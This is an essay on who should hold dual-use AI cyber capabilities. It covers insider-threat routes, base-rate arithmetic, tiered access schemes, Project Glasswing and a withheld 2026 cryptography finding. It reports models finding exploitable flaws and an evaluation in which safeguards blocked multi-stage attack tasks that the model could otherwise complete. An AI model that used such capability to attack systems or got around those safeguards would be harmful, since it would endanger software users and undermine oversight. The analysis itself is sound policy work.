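# When trusted defenders turn harmful, and what that means for defensive AI deployment

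## What a trusted defender is, and the ways one can turn harmful

Protecting something often takes the same abilities as attacking it. A locksmith who lets people back into their own homes could also open anyone else's. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computers. These testers use the same methods as criminals, but they have the company's permission and report the weak points to it. An ability that serves both protection and attack is called a dual-use capability. Finding and exploiting software flaws is a pressing example because AI models have become good at it.

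The common way to decide who may hold such a capability is to vet people first. Vetting means any checks made before someone gets access, such as checks on their identity, criminal record, employer and stated purpose. A vetted defender is a person or organisation that has passed vetting and received a dangerous capability for protective work. The broader term "holder" covers anyone or anything with a restricted capability, including an AI system. Some people propose defensive AI systems, which would hold the capability themselves and act to protect others with limited human direction.

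In a trusted access programme, an AI company relaxes a model's safeguards for users it has verified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies this by pointing out that the same request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a developer who wants to patch them or from someone who wants to break in. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on who is asking, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes as a move away from restricting what models can do.

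Knowing who someone is does not tell you what they will do later. The Navy denied Thomas Egan a security clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, and he lost his labourer's job at a submarine refit base. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that an outside board could not second-guess the denial. Justice Blackmun wrote that a clearance is "only an attempt to predict" someone's future behaviour, and he quoted an earlier court's description of such prediction as "an inexact science at best". On his account, a clearance decision is not a judgement of character. An agency may reject a loyal applicant who has close relatives in a hostile country, and by the same reasoning, approval means only that the agency predicts the applicant will behave well.

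Most research on forecasts that fail is called insider threat research. NPSA, the UK government's authority on physical and personnel security, used to define an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. Since May 2023 it has defined an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. It changed the definition partly because much harm comes from people who intended none, and partly because the old one did not distinguish everyone with access from the few who become a threat. The term "holder" is neutral in the same way.

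### Five routes to harm

NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a set of training modules, warns that different kinds of insider event need different strategies. It helps to distinguish five ways a holder of dangerous capabilities can turn harmful: betrayal, compromised access, coercion, negligence, and a change in the holder's aims or leadership.

Betrayal is deliberate harm by someone whose access was properly granted, such as a locksmith who copies a client's key and comes back at night. NPSA teaches that a deliberate act needs capability, opportunity and motivation together. Granting access supplies the first two, so whether the holder betrays that trust depends almost entirely on motivation, which is the hardest of the three to observe. A vetting check can only detect what exists on the day it is done, and someone who turns in the sixth year may have passed honestly in the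 first. Continuous vetting addresses this by checking records and conduct for as long as access lasts. Other safeguards work even if nobody sees the betrayal coming. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) lists 21 recommended practices from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. They include separation of duties, so that no one person can complete a dangerous action alone, and least privilege, so that each person has only the access the task requires.

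Access is compromised when someone who was never vetted steals the locksmith's tools, or the tester's password, and uses them. The holder may have done nothing wrong, and a better background check on them would not have helped, because someone else is acting. The remedy is account security, so OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) requires vetted defenders to use login methods that resist phishing, the trick of luring people into handing over their credentials. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), classes a click on a phishing link as an accident. This describes the employee's mistake but gives no separate category to the intruder who then uses the account. Security Magazine treats compromised insiders as a separate category, which is more useful for choosing a safeguard.

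Coercion falls between these, because the holder acts knowingly but under threat. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, coded the motives of 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences. Coercion made up 7 of the 100 motives she recorded for people who began before 1980, and only 4 of the 263 for people who began later. Her explanation is that threats against relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain and threats to expose someone as gay largely disappeared from the 1990s on. This can't fully explain the drop, which already appears among those who began in the 1980s. If she is even partly right, the danger lay more in the holders' circumstances than in the holders themselves, which suggests several safeguards. Vetting can look for pressure points, and requiring a second person's approval makes one frightened person less useful to a blackmailer.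 Holders also need a way to report a threat without losing their jobs, because if admitting an embarrassing secret costs them their access, the blackmailer can use that as a second threat.

Negligence involves no wish to harm anyone. CISA separates people who know the rules and ignore them, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, from people who make a mistake, such as mistyping an email address. Seniority doesn't prevent either. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from the parent department. Loyalty checks do little to prevent such incidents. Osterritter's list includes training, secure backups, and arranging work to reduce stress and mistakes, all of which allow for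 mistakes by well-meaning people. NPSA notes that accidents can do as much damage as deliberate acts.

A change in the holder's aims or leadership matters most when the holder is an organisation. A new owner might buy a security company that has passed every check, or an agency might gain access under one government and then take orders from the next. Each employee may still follow instructions faithfully, and no one need have deceived the people who granted access, but the capability now serves a purpose those people never approved. Screening individual employees would miss this. Guarding against it requires access that expires unless renewed, a new check whenever ownership, leadership or purpose changes, and a working way to withdraw access already granted (revocation). An AI system could change in a similar way through an update or a new operator's instructions.

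Real cases mix the routes. Herbig describes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who let a friend, Tai Shen Kuo, copy from a classified report in exchange for cash. Bergersen betrayed his employer on purpose, but he was also deceived about whom he was helping. He believed the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was working for China. Investigators also tend to see the conduct before they learn the cause. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. An organisation that guards only against betrayal will probably misread some incidents.

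### How to count the harm

The simplest figure is the share of holders ever caught doing harm, but a statement such as "one per cent of licence holders offend" means little without a time period. EUPATI, a European organisation that teaches patients about medical research, illustrates the problem with a 2% risk of dying from open-heart surgery, which could refer to the first day, the first week or something longer.

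A rate per person-year accounts for time. It is the number of harmful events divided by the total years that all holders had access, so ten people with access for five years each contribute fifty person-years. CDC's *Lesson 3*, from a US public health textbook, lists this kind of measure, the incidence rate, separately from the incidence proportion. Either can serve as a base rate, which is how common an event is in a whole population before anyone knows anything about a particular member. Neither measures how bad the events are, which requires a separate figure for the harm per event.

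The three measures can rank the same groups in opposite orders. The numbers below are invented. Each group has 1,000 holders, and there is one event for each person caught.

| Invented group | Years of access each | Holders caught | Share ever caught | Events per 1,000 person-years | Loss per event | Loss per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 20 | 20 | 2% | 1 | $50,000 | $50 |
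| Penetration testers | 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | $50,000 | $250 |
| Laboratory staff | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | $100 million | $10,000 |

The share of testers ever caught causing harm is a quarter of the share of locksmiths, but only because the testers have had access for much less time. Per year of access, the testers are five times as dangerous. If they kept their access for twenty years and the rate stayed the same, nearly one in ten would cause harm.

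The laboratory staff have the best record on both counts but by far the largest loss per person-year, 200 times the locksmiths'. That figure rests on a single event. If the true rate were three times the observed rate, a group of this size would still produce one case or none about a fifth of the time. If the event had not yet happened, the records would show no losses, and anyone judging a new and very dangerous capability by its first few quiet years is in roughly the same position.

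SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had suffered insider-related data loss within 18 months. Because the research counts organisations, a firm counts towards the 77% even if only one of its ten thousand employees was careless. The figure therefore can't be turned into a rate for holders.

### Cases that nobody counts

Every count so far includes only people who were caught. If detection finds a quarter of the trusted people who turn harmful, the true number is four times the recorded one, but usually nobody knows whether the fraction is a quarter or a tenth. Herbig says she has no doubt that there are other espionage cases that never became public, and still more that nobody has uncovered.

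Part of the reason is that cases can take decades to discover. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, passed classified documents to an Israeli handler between 1979 and 1985. He retired in 1990, and the FBI arrested him in 2008. For more than two decades, any count of trustworthy cleared employees would have included him. Recent years therefore tend to look better than they were, because their cases have had less time to surface.

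Other offenders never appear in a count of espionage convictions. Prosecutors often accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge, sometimes to keep secrets out of open court, and agencies have let some offenders retire. Herbig kept such people in her data where the evidence was clear. When a company quietly dismisses a thief, there is even less of a record. Counting offenders can also overstate the harm done, because Herbig's cases include failed attempts. A quarter of those who began after 1990 were stopped before they passed anything on.

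Undercounting matters more when it is uneven. Suppose two companies each have ten harmful holders. One logs everything and catches eight, while the other barely looks and catches two. The company with the better safeguards appears four times worse. Readers therefore need to know how thoroughly a company looked before treating its low rate as good news.

An accurate rate of harm among vetted people doesn't show whether the vetting works. Suppose vetted testers cause 2 harmful events per 1,000 person-years. If unvetted people with the same access would also cause 2, the checks achieve nothing. If they would cause 40, the checks prevent 95% of those events. The comparison with unvetted people is often the useful one, but it is hard to make because people normally have to pass the checks to get access. The general public is a poor substitute, since most people have neither the skill nor the opportunity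 to misuse the same capability.

Herbig's data come close to allowing a comparison, because a growing proportion of the offenders she studied held no security clearance. But calculating a rate of offending would require knowing how many people without clearances had a chance to spy. Some offenders without clearances reached secrets only through a partner who had access, as in the case of Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied together for Cuba for three decades.

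The expected harm from a group of people who hold a dangerous capability is roughly the number of holders, times the years of access, times the rate at which they turn harmful per person-year, times the harm per event. Disagreements about who should hold such capabilities are largely disagreements about these factors. People differ on how often holders turn, whether anyone can foresee it without flagging too many harmless people, whether those who grant access can withdraw it in time, and how much harm one holder can do before they withdraw it. If a single holder can do enough damage, the expected harm is large even when the rate is very low.

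## The case for giving vetted defenders powerful AI first

People who favour trusted access programmes can concede that some vetted defenders will turn harmful. They argue that attackers will soon have the same capabilities anyway, so whoever maintains important software should have them first. This argument rests on four premises.

One reason to give vetted defenders powerful AI first is that attackers will get similar capabilities. Anthropic predicted in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the best-known programme of this kind, that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Rival companies train comparable models, and intelligence services can build or steal their own. Criminals can use open-weight models, which nobody can take back because their developers publish the files needed to run them. If attackers could not get these capabilities, keeping them from everyone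 would look much better.

A head start helps defenders only if they can also repair the weaknesses they find. Attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw on any machine that has the update, so searching first gives defenders a lasting advantage. But someone has to find the flaw, someone has to write a patch, and users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than writing or installing patches.

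The argument also assumes that companies can tell defenders from attackers well enough. This is easy in some cases. Apple, for example, has good reason to look for flaws in its own operating system, and it writes the patches. It is harder when someone who says they are a freelance researcher asks for help breaking into a router, because that person could be an attacker.

Finally, misuse by the defenders has to do less harm than their access prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one holder's access prevents $1 million of losses a year and that one betrayal causes $1 billion of losses. Access is then worthwhile only if fewer than one holder in a thousand turns harmful each year. If a betrayal causes $10 billion of losses, the limit is one in ten thousand. This comparison excludes damage that a holder could have done with a public model, and losses prevented by repairing flaws that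 a public model would also have found.

### Differential access

In a June 2025 framework, researchers named this strategy "differential access", meaning shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The researchers objected that AI companies were deciding on access mainly by asking how someone might misuse a capability. Refusing everyone is also risky, because defenders who have never used such a model will be badly prepared if adversaries develop or steal a similar one. The researchers call this an "offensive overhang".

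They describe three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous. *Promote access* is for lower-risk capabilities, which the developer makes widely available and helps defenders adopt, for example by offering discounts. *Manage access* involves tiers, identity checks and closer monitoring. *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as one that would give a small criminal gang the powers of a national intelligence service. Even then, the researchers want a few defenders to benefit, directly or indirectly.

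To choose between them, a developer first rates the model on a scale from no cyber skill to the skill of a well-resourced state, using its highest score in any area as the overall rating. It then rates defenders on criticality (how much everyone else depends on them) and maturity (how well they can secure and use the model). Apple and Microsoft score high on both, which makes them "keystone defenders". Many power companies are critical but lack the staff to use the model, so giving it to the security firms that serve them may make more sense. Independent researchers are less critical, but they can find flaws in software that many others use.

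The framework includes four example schemes:

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Early access, higher usage limits, financial incentives |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage access | Many independent researchers and academics | Help with restricted work, such as writing a demonstration attack, under closer logging |
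| Rapid response force | Manage access | A small group of keystone defenders | Early use of new models to find flaws before software ships |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by default | Almost nobody directly | Reports from the model's operator, who attacks clients' systems with permission |

The researchers offer less on misuse by the chosen defenders themselves. They would require defenders to have a clean record, working oversight of AI use and no major regulatory violations. They expect the risk of stolen credentials and deliberate misuse to grow as more independent researchers gain access, and that group would be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became more capable. For the rapid response force, they suggest removing AI abilities the work doesn't need, such as dangerous biology, partly so that an insider can't acquire them.

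More surprisingly, their example for the top tier gives keystone defenders a model with minimal safeguards, capable of automating plainly malicious operations, because mature organisations can use it well and keep thieves out. This addresses compromised access well but betrayal poorly, because strong defences against outsiders are little evidence of what an organisation's own staff or future leaders will do. Monitoring would help, but the researchers expect defenders to resist sharing logs that contain client data or details of their own defences. They also point out that AI companies competing for customers have a reason to monitor defenders less closely. They do not estimate how often a chosen defender would turn harmful, and without that estimate nobody can check the last premise.

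### Two companies, two ways of choosing

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which resembles the framework's scheme for security researchers, in February 2026. It later expanded the programme around GPT‑5.5 and a version of that model called GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

Anthropic began more narrowly. On April 7 it announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but would let selected organisations use it through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

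The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The arrangement was close to the framework's rapid response force.

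Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that defenders should get access first but disagreed about how many. Anthropic picked organisations by the importance of their software, so a few hundred holders could protect billions of users, but a hospital's security team or an unaffiliated researcher had to wait. OpenAI's method can reach people like that, but it involves more holders, more years of access and more reliance on identity checks. Anthropic defended its caution in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), arguing that nobody, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

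The gap narrowed over the year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced security tools that run the newer Mythos 5 in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested patch. Customers can benefit from the model but cannot ask it for an attack, much as in the framework's testing service. On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider three-tier programme whose lowest tier accepts some individual researchers.

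### What Glasswing found, and what got repaired

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws, about a quarter, had so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' count comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

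Severity ratings depend on who gives them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This gap is a reason to check who rated the findings in the 33,000 figure, though that figure isn't necessarily inflated by the same amount, since much of it comes from partners examining their own code.

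Outsiders don't know how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners repaired. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed a number, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products without announcing it.

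The record of fixing open-source flaws looks poor. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By November 2, the ledger listed 37,966 findings of every severity, with 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, considers this a staggering failure.

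That judges repair too harshly, because most of the findings had never reached anyone who could fix them. By Garrity's count in September, about 2,500 of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, and maintainers had fixed about 8% of those. The ledger may also miss repairs, since Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202.

Still, 8% is low because checking and fixing a flaw takes human work, often by volunteers, and not every report deserves the effort. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security product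 patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that wasn't restricted to vetted defenders. This matters for the head-start premise because it suggests that repair depends at least as much on who controls the code as on who has the best model.

Firms also have to apply a patch once it is written. In data from 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws had been open for more than 90 days (Zorz 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). This snapshot exaggerates the typical delay, since flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of it, but it does show that many known weaknesses stay open for months.

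### What is missing is a comparison

In September, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 300 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. By November 9, the count was 2 of 442. Supporters can call this a success because defenders found the flaws first, but sceptics can argue that the flaws never much interested attackers, which would also explain the low rate.

Todd reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is roughly the rate for flaws in general. At that rate, about four in 300 flaws would be attacked, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. So confirmed attacks on only 2 of Glasswing's 300 flaws are weak evidence that those flaws were any safer than others. The newest flaws have also had the least time to be attacked, and the count can't include attacks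 that nobody has noticed.

A better test would compare the number of successful attacks on similar organisations with and without early access. The June expansion makes a rough comparison possible, because about 150 organisations joined eight weeks after the first 50. But Anthropic presumably chose the first group because attacks on it would matter most, and eight weeks is a short time to see a difference.

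The repair figures also do not measure misuse by the organisations that hold access. Even if all 150 newcomers had access from June 2, Glasswing would have accumulated at most about 77 organisation-years of access by October 6. If the true rate of betrayal were 4% per organisation per year, there would be about a one in twenty chance that no betrayals would occur in a programme of that size. A record with no betrayals therefore could not establish that the rate is as low as one in a thousand, the limit in the invented example above. The risks also include compromised access, such as the unauthorised use of Mythos.

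### How long the lead lasted

Some experts doubt that the lead was ever large. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) rejects the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's experience is limited evidence against his view. The 271 flaws were more than ten times what Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, but that compares Mythos only with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. The lead was probably real for those two tasks and smaller for ordinary bug-hunting.

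OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, the closest competitor, matched only part of Mythos Preview's performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, runs two simulations of multistep cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, while GPT‑5.5 completed one in the institute's evaluation. *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity*, from the technology services company WWT, describes Microsoft's MDASH system reaching the top of CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, with a score of 88.45%. This is weak evidence of a rival catching up, because Microsoft was a Glasswing partner.

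A rival's success doesn't immediately arm attackers, though, if the rival also restricts its model. By October, Anthropic's generally available Claude Opus 5.5 could complete 34 of 50 multi-stage attack tasks with its safeguards off. With them on, as they are for ordinary users, it completed none, because the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt. By then, the safeguards were keeping the capability from the public, so the defenders' remaining lead depended on how well they worked. An open-weight model of similar ability would end that lead, since users can remove its safeguards. The comparisons above all involve closed models, so they don't show when that might happen.

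How long a lead defenders need depends on how fast they can fix flaws. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and the industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes the details. A lead of a few weeks is enough for a browser maker that can send an update to every user, but not for a volunteer with a queue of reports or a company that leaves known flaws open for months.

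Export controls can also shorten defenders' lead. The security company Fluid Attacks describes how US controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but at first only some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still arranging wider access for Glasswing partners. Any competitor not subject to the controls could keep working in the meantime.

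New models can renew the lead, as Mythos 5 did after Mythos Preview, but the risk from choosing the wrong holder is greatest when early access is most valuable. Early in a lead, a defender can find flaws that attackers can't, but one who turns harmful can also do damage that others can't. Both the protection from early access and the added harm from a betrayal shrink once everyone has a similar model.

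## The case for opening access to everyone, and the case for withholding it

Giving vetted defenders early access is a compromise, and it has critics on both sides. Some would drop the vetting and give everyone access. Others hold that a few capabilities are so harmful that no group should have them, however carefully vetted.

### Why open access might be safer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has written some of the best-known arguments for open access. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't automatically find the good directions. He proposes speeding up technology while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and in *d/acc* (2025)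 he gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

Unlike differential access, which starts by choosing who gets a tool, d/acc starts by choosing which tools to build. That approach works well for some technologies. Stronger encryption in a messaging app protects its users without helping thieves, so nobody needs to vet the people who install it. But a model that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, so calling it defensive doesn't settle who should have it. On that question, d/acc offers its "decentralized and democratic" part, a preference for spreading power widely.

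Buterin defended that preference in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had supported a plan in which safety-minded AI companies build the most dangerous AI before anyone else, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. The plan covers far more than cybersecurity, but its reasoning resembles the case for vetted access because both let careful people go first.

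Buterin's objection draws on Alexander's own earlier distinction between asymmetric and symmetric weapons. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are in the right. Alexander's example was logical debate, because under good conditions it's easier to argue for something true. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are in the wrong. Buterin thinks that companies racing ahead because "we are the good guys" are using a symmetric weapon, and that their rivals may sincerely believe the same about themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he expects an arms race if several laboratories follow such a plan.

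A model that finds security flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. A trusted access programme favours defenders only to the extent that the company running it chooses the right users, and supporters of open access doubt that companies will.

Many defenders would never get through the vetting process. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories. An honest volunteer who has no employer or publishes under a pseudonym may fail an identity check, and others will never find the time to apply. Nationality can matter too, as it did when US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5.

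Companies may also decide who gets access based on their own interests. Anthropic sells security tools and decides which other security firms may use its strongest models, so it could hold back a competitor and say it was being cautious. Having this motive doesn't prove that it has done so. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI, yet both were among Glasswing's launch partners. A small start-up would be easier to turn away, though, since few people would notice. Buterin fears more broadly that AI will be "dominated by a small group of people in one country".

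Finally, independent defenders can correct one another. Garrity needed both a public ledger and the maintainers' own judgements to show that Claude rated open-source flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. If a handful of partners had kept the findings private, Claude's ratings might have gone unchallenged.

The argument about small defenders seems the strongest of these, but it supports wide access to useful models more clearly than it supports removing every restriction. Some of Anthropic's customers have already used a public model to patch their own code quickly. Small defenders may get most of what they need from such models, without a tool that also writes working attacks.

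### Wide access also arms attackers

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they reason that AI makes sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more attackers, who will then threaten hospitals and water treatment plants. Some of the signatories sell security products, so they benefit from alarm. Their reasoning still holds up, because opening access would help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but would do much less to help a hospital install patches on machines it may not be able to switch off.

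How much this matters depends on which attackers gain. A public model adds little for a national intelligence service, which already has skilled people, but a small criminal gang or a volunteer maintainer may gain a great deal. A gang can use the same flaw against thousands of victims until they install a patch, which a single maintainer can write for all of them. Neither d/acc nor the companies' warning is enough to settle which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a browser that updates itself and a water plant running fifteen-year-old software.

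A company that lets anyone use its model through an account can still watch for misuse and close accounts, but it permanently gives up both powers if it releases an open-weight model. EconoTimes reports that Buterin sees open-weight models as a way to reduce closed laboratories' advantage and spread defensive tools. But a company may not be able to tighten its rules if they prove too loose, whereas it can relax strict rules later, as Anthropic did when it widened its programme in October. This is a good reason to open access in steps when nobody knows how harmful a capability will be.

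Buterin wants distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight alongside openness. He rates his confidence in his reply to Alexander as "medium". His view is most convincing if those defences exist before a dangerous model becomes public.

### The December 2026 cryptography decision

Withholding had a major test at the end of 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that an update really came from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard for an attacker to solve.

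The companies did not name any algorithm and would not publish their methods. They had told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them, and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Both companies disclose some such discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. On November 30, Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption. None of those results threatened systems in use, but the December findings affect cryptography that is in use, though the companies see no immediate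 threat to the public. That difference probably explains why Anthropic published the earlier work and withheld the later findings.

Supporters of withholding can use this example to make a strong case even if vetting works well. An attack on a common algorithm could expose everyone who uses it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so an attack could also expose old secrets. Closing a user's account wouldn't erase their knowledge of a mathematical method, and one careless or disloyal person who knew it could publish it.

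Most defenders also have no use for the method. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without knowing how the attack on its old system works. Giving the method to a thousand honest banks would therefore protect almost nobody, and any of those banks could leak it. This argument doesn't apply as easily to the ordinary software bugs that Glasswing's partners look for, because someone has to understand a bug before they can fix it.

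Some experts need to know how good AI-assisted attacks are. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) asks designers to choose key sizes that can withstand these attacks, which is hard to do without that knowledge.

### How long a secret like this can last

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published that article the day before the joint statement, and the companies cite it in their defence. She accepts caution about disclosure, particularly while people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but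 her point about containment doesn't depend on that.

The December findings are some evidence for it. Two companies, working separately, found weaknesses of this kind within months. They haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. If they did, another laboratory could find them the same way, and if they didn't, there may be more to find. The companies note that "American labs are not the only research labs".

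Secrecy can then protect systems for a while, but probably not permanently, and its value depends on whether people replace the weak algorithms before someone else finds the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, though they previously expected this to take several years. Others will be slower. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment working for decades.

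Outsiders briefed on a secret can also quickly let it slip, before anyone rediscovers it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes a small example involving the lattice papers. On November 29 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted the title of Anthropic's paper as a hash, a scrambled code that would let him prove later that he had known it. He had not mixed in any random characters, so others could check guesses against the code, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title. No harm followed, because a title reveals far less than a method and Anthropic published the papers that evening.

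### Withholding still leaves holders

The plainest objection to giving nobody access is that some people always have it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes knowledge of the flaws as becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. Neither company has disclosed how many people that is.

More people know something about the discovery, though perhaps not the method. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects public reactions, including a post in which Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing. British officials also confirmed that the discovery exists. Even if the original researchers destroyed their notes, anyone who can use the unreleased models without safeguards might be able to find the weaknesses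 again, so safeguards on those models are as important as securing the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend testing for such a capability, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They don't argue that nobody should hold it, and anyone who believes that would have to object to the testing too. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. He considers such a halt unwise and expects it to fail. A halt might prevent new discoveries at the two companies, but current holders would keep what they already know, and rivals abroad could continue.

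Deciding who gets access also raises a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it can exploit a weakness that others haven't repaired. The US government has a procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy. He wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they hear.

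Meanwhile, defenders outside the circle have had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who works on open-source cryptography, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda thought RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Hurst read the same advisory and was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. Prince told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, so a team relying on RSA would get different advice depending on whom it believed.

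Supporters of open access value this sort of mutual checking, but it couldn't settle the dispute because none of the outsiders arguing in public had the evidence. The practical harm was smaller than it might seem. Hurst points out that people can move to the post-quantum standards without settling the dispute, and Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would abandon one of the suspect curves. Outsiders still can't judge how urgent the danger is. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" and joined two other federal bodies in finding no immediate and widespread threat.

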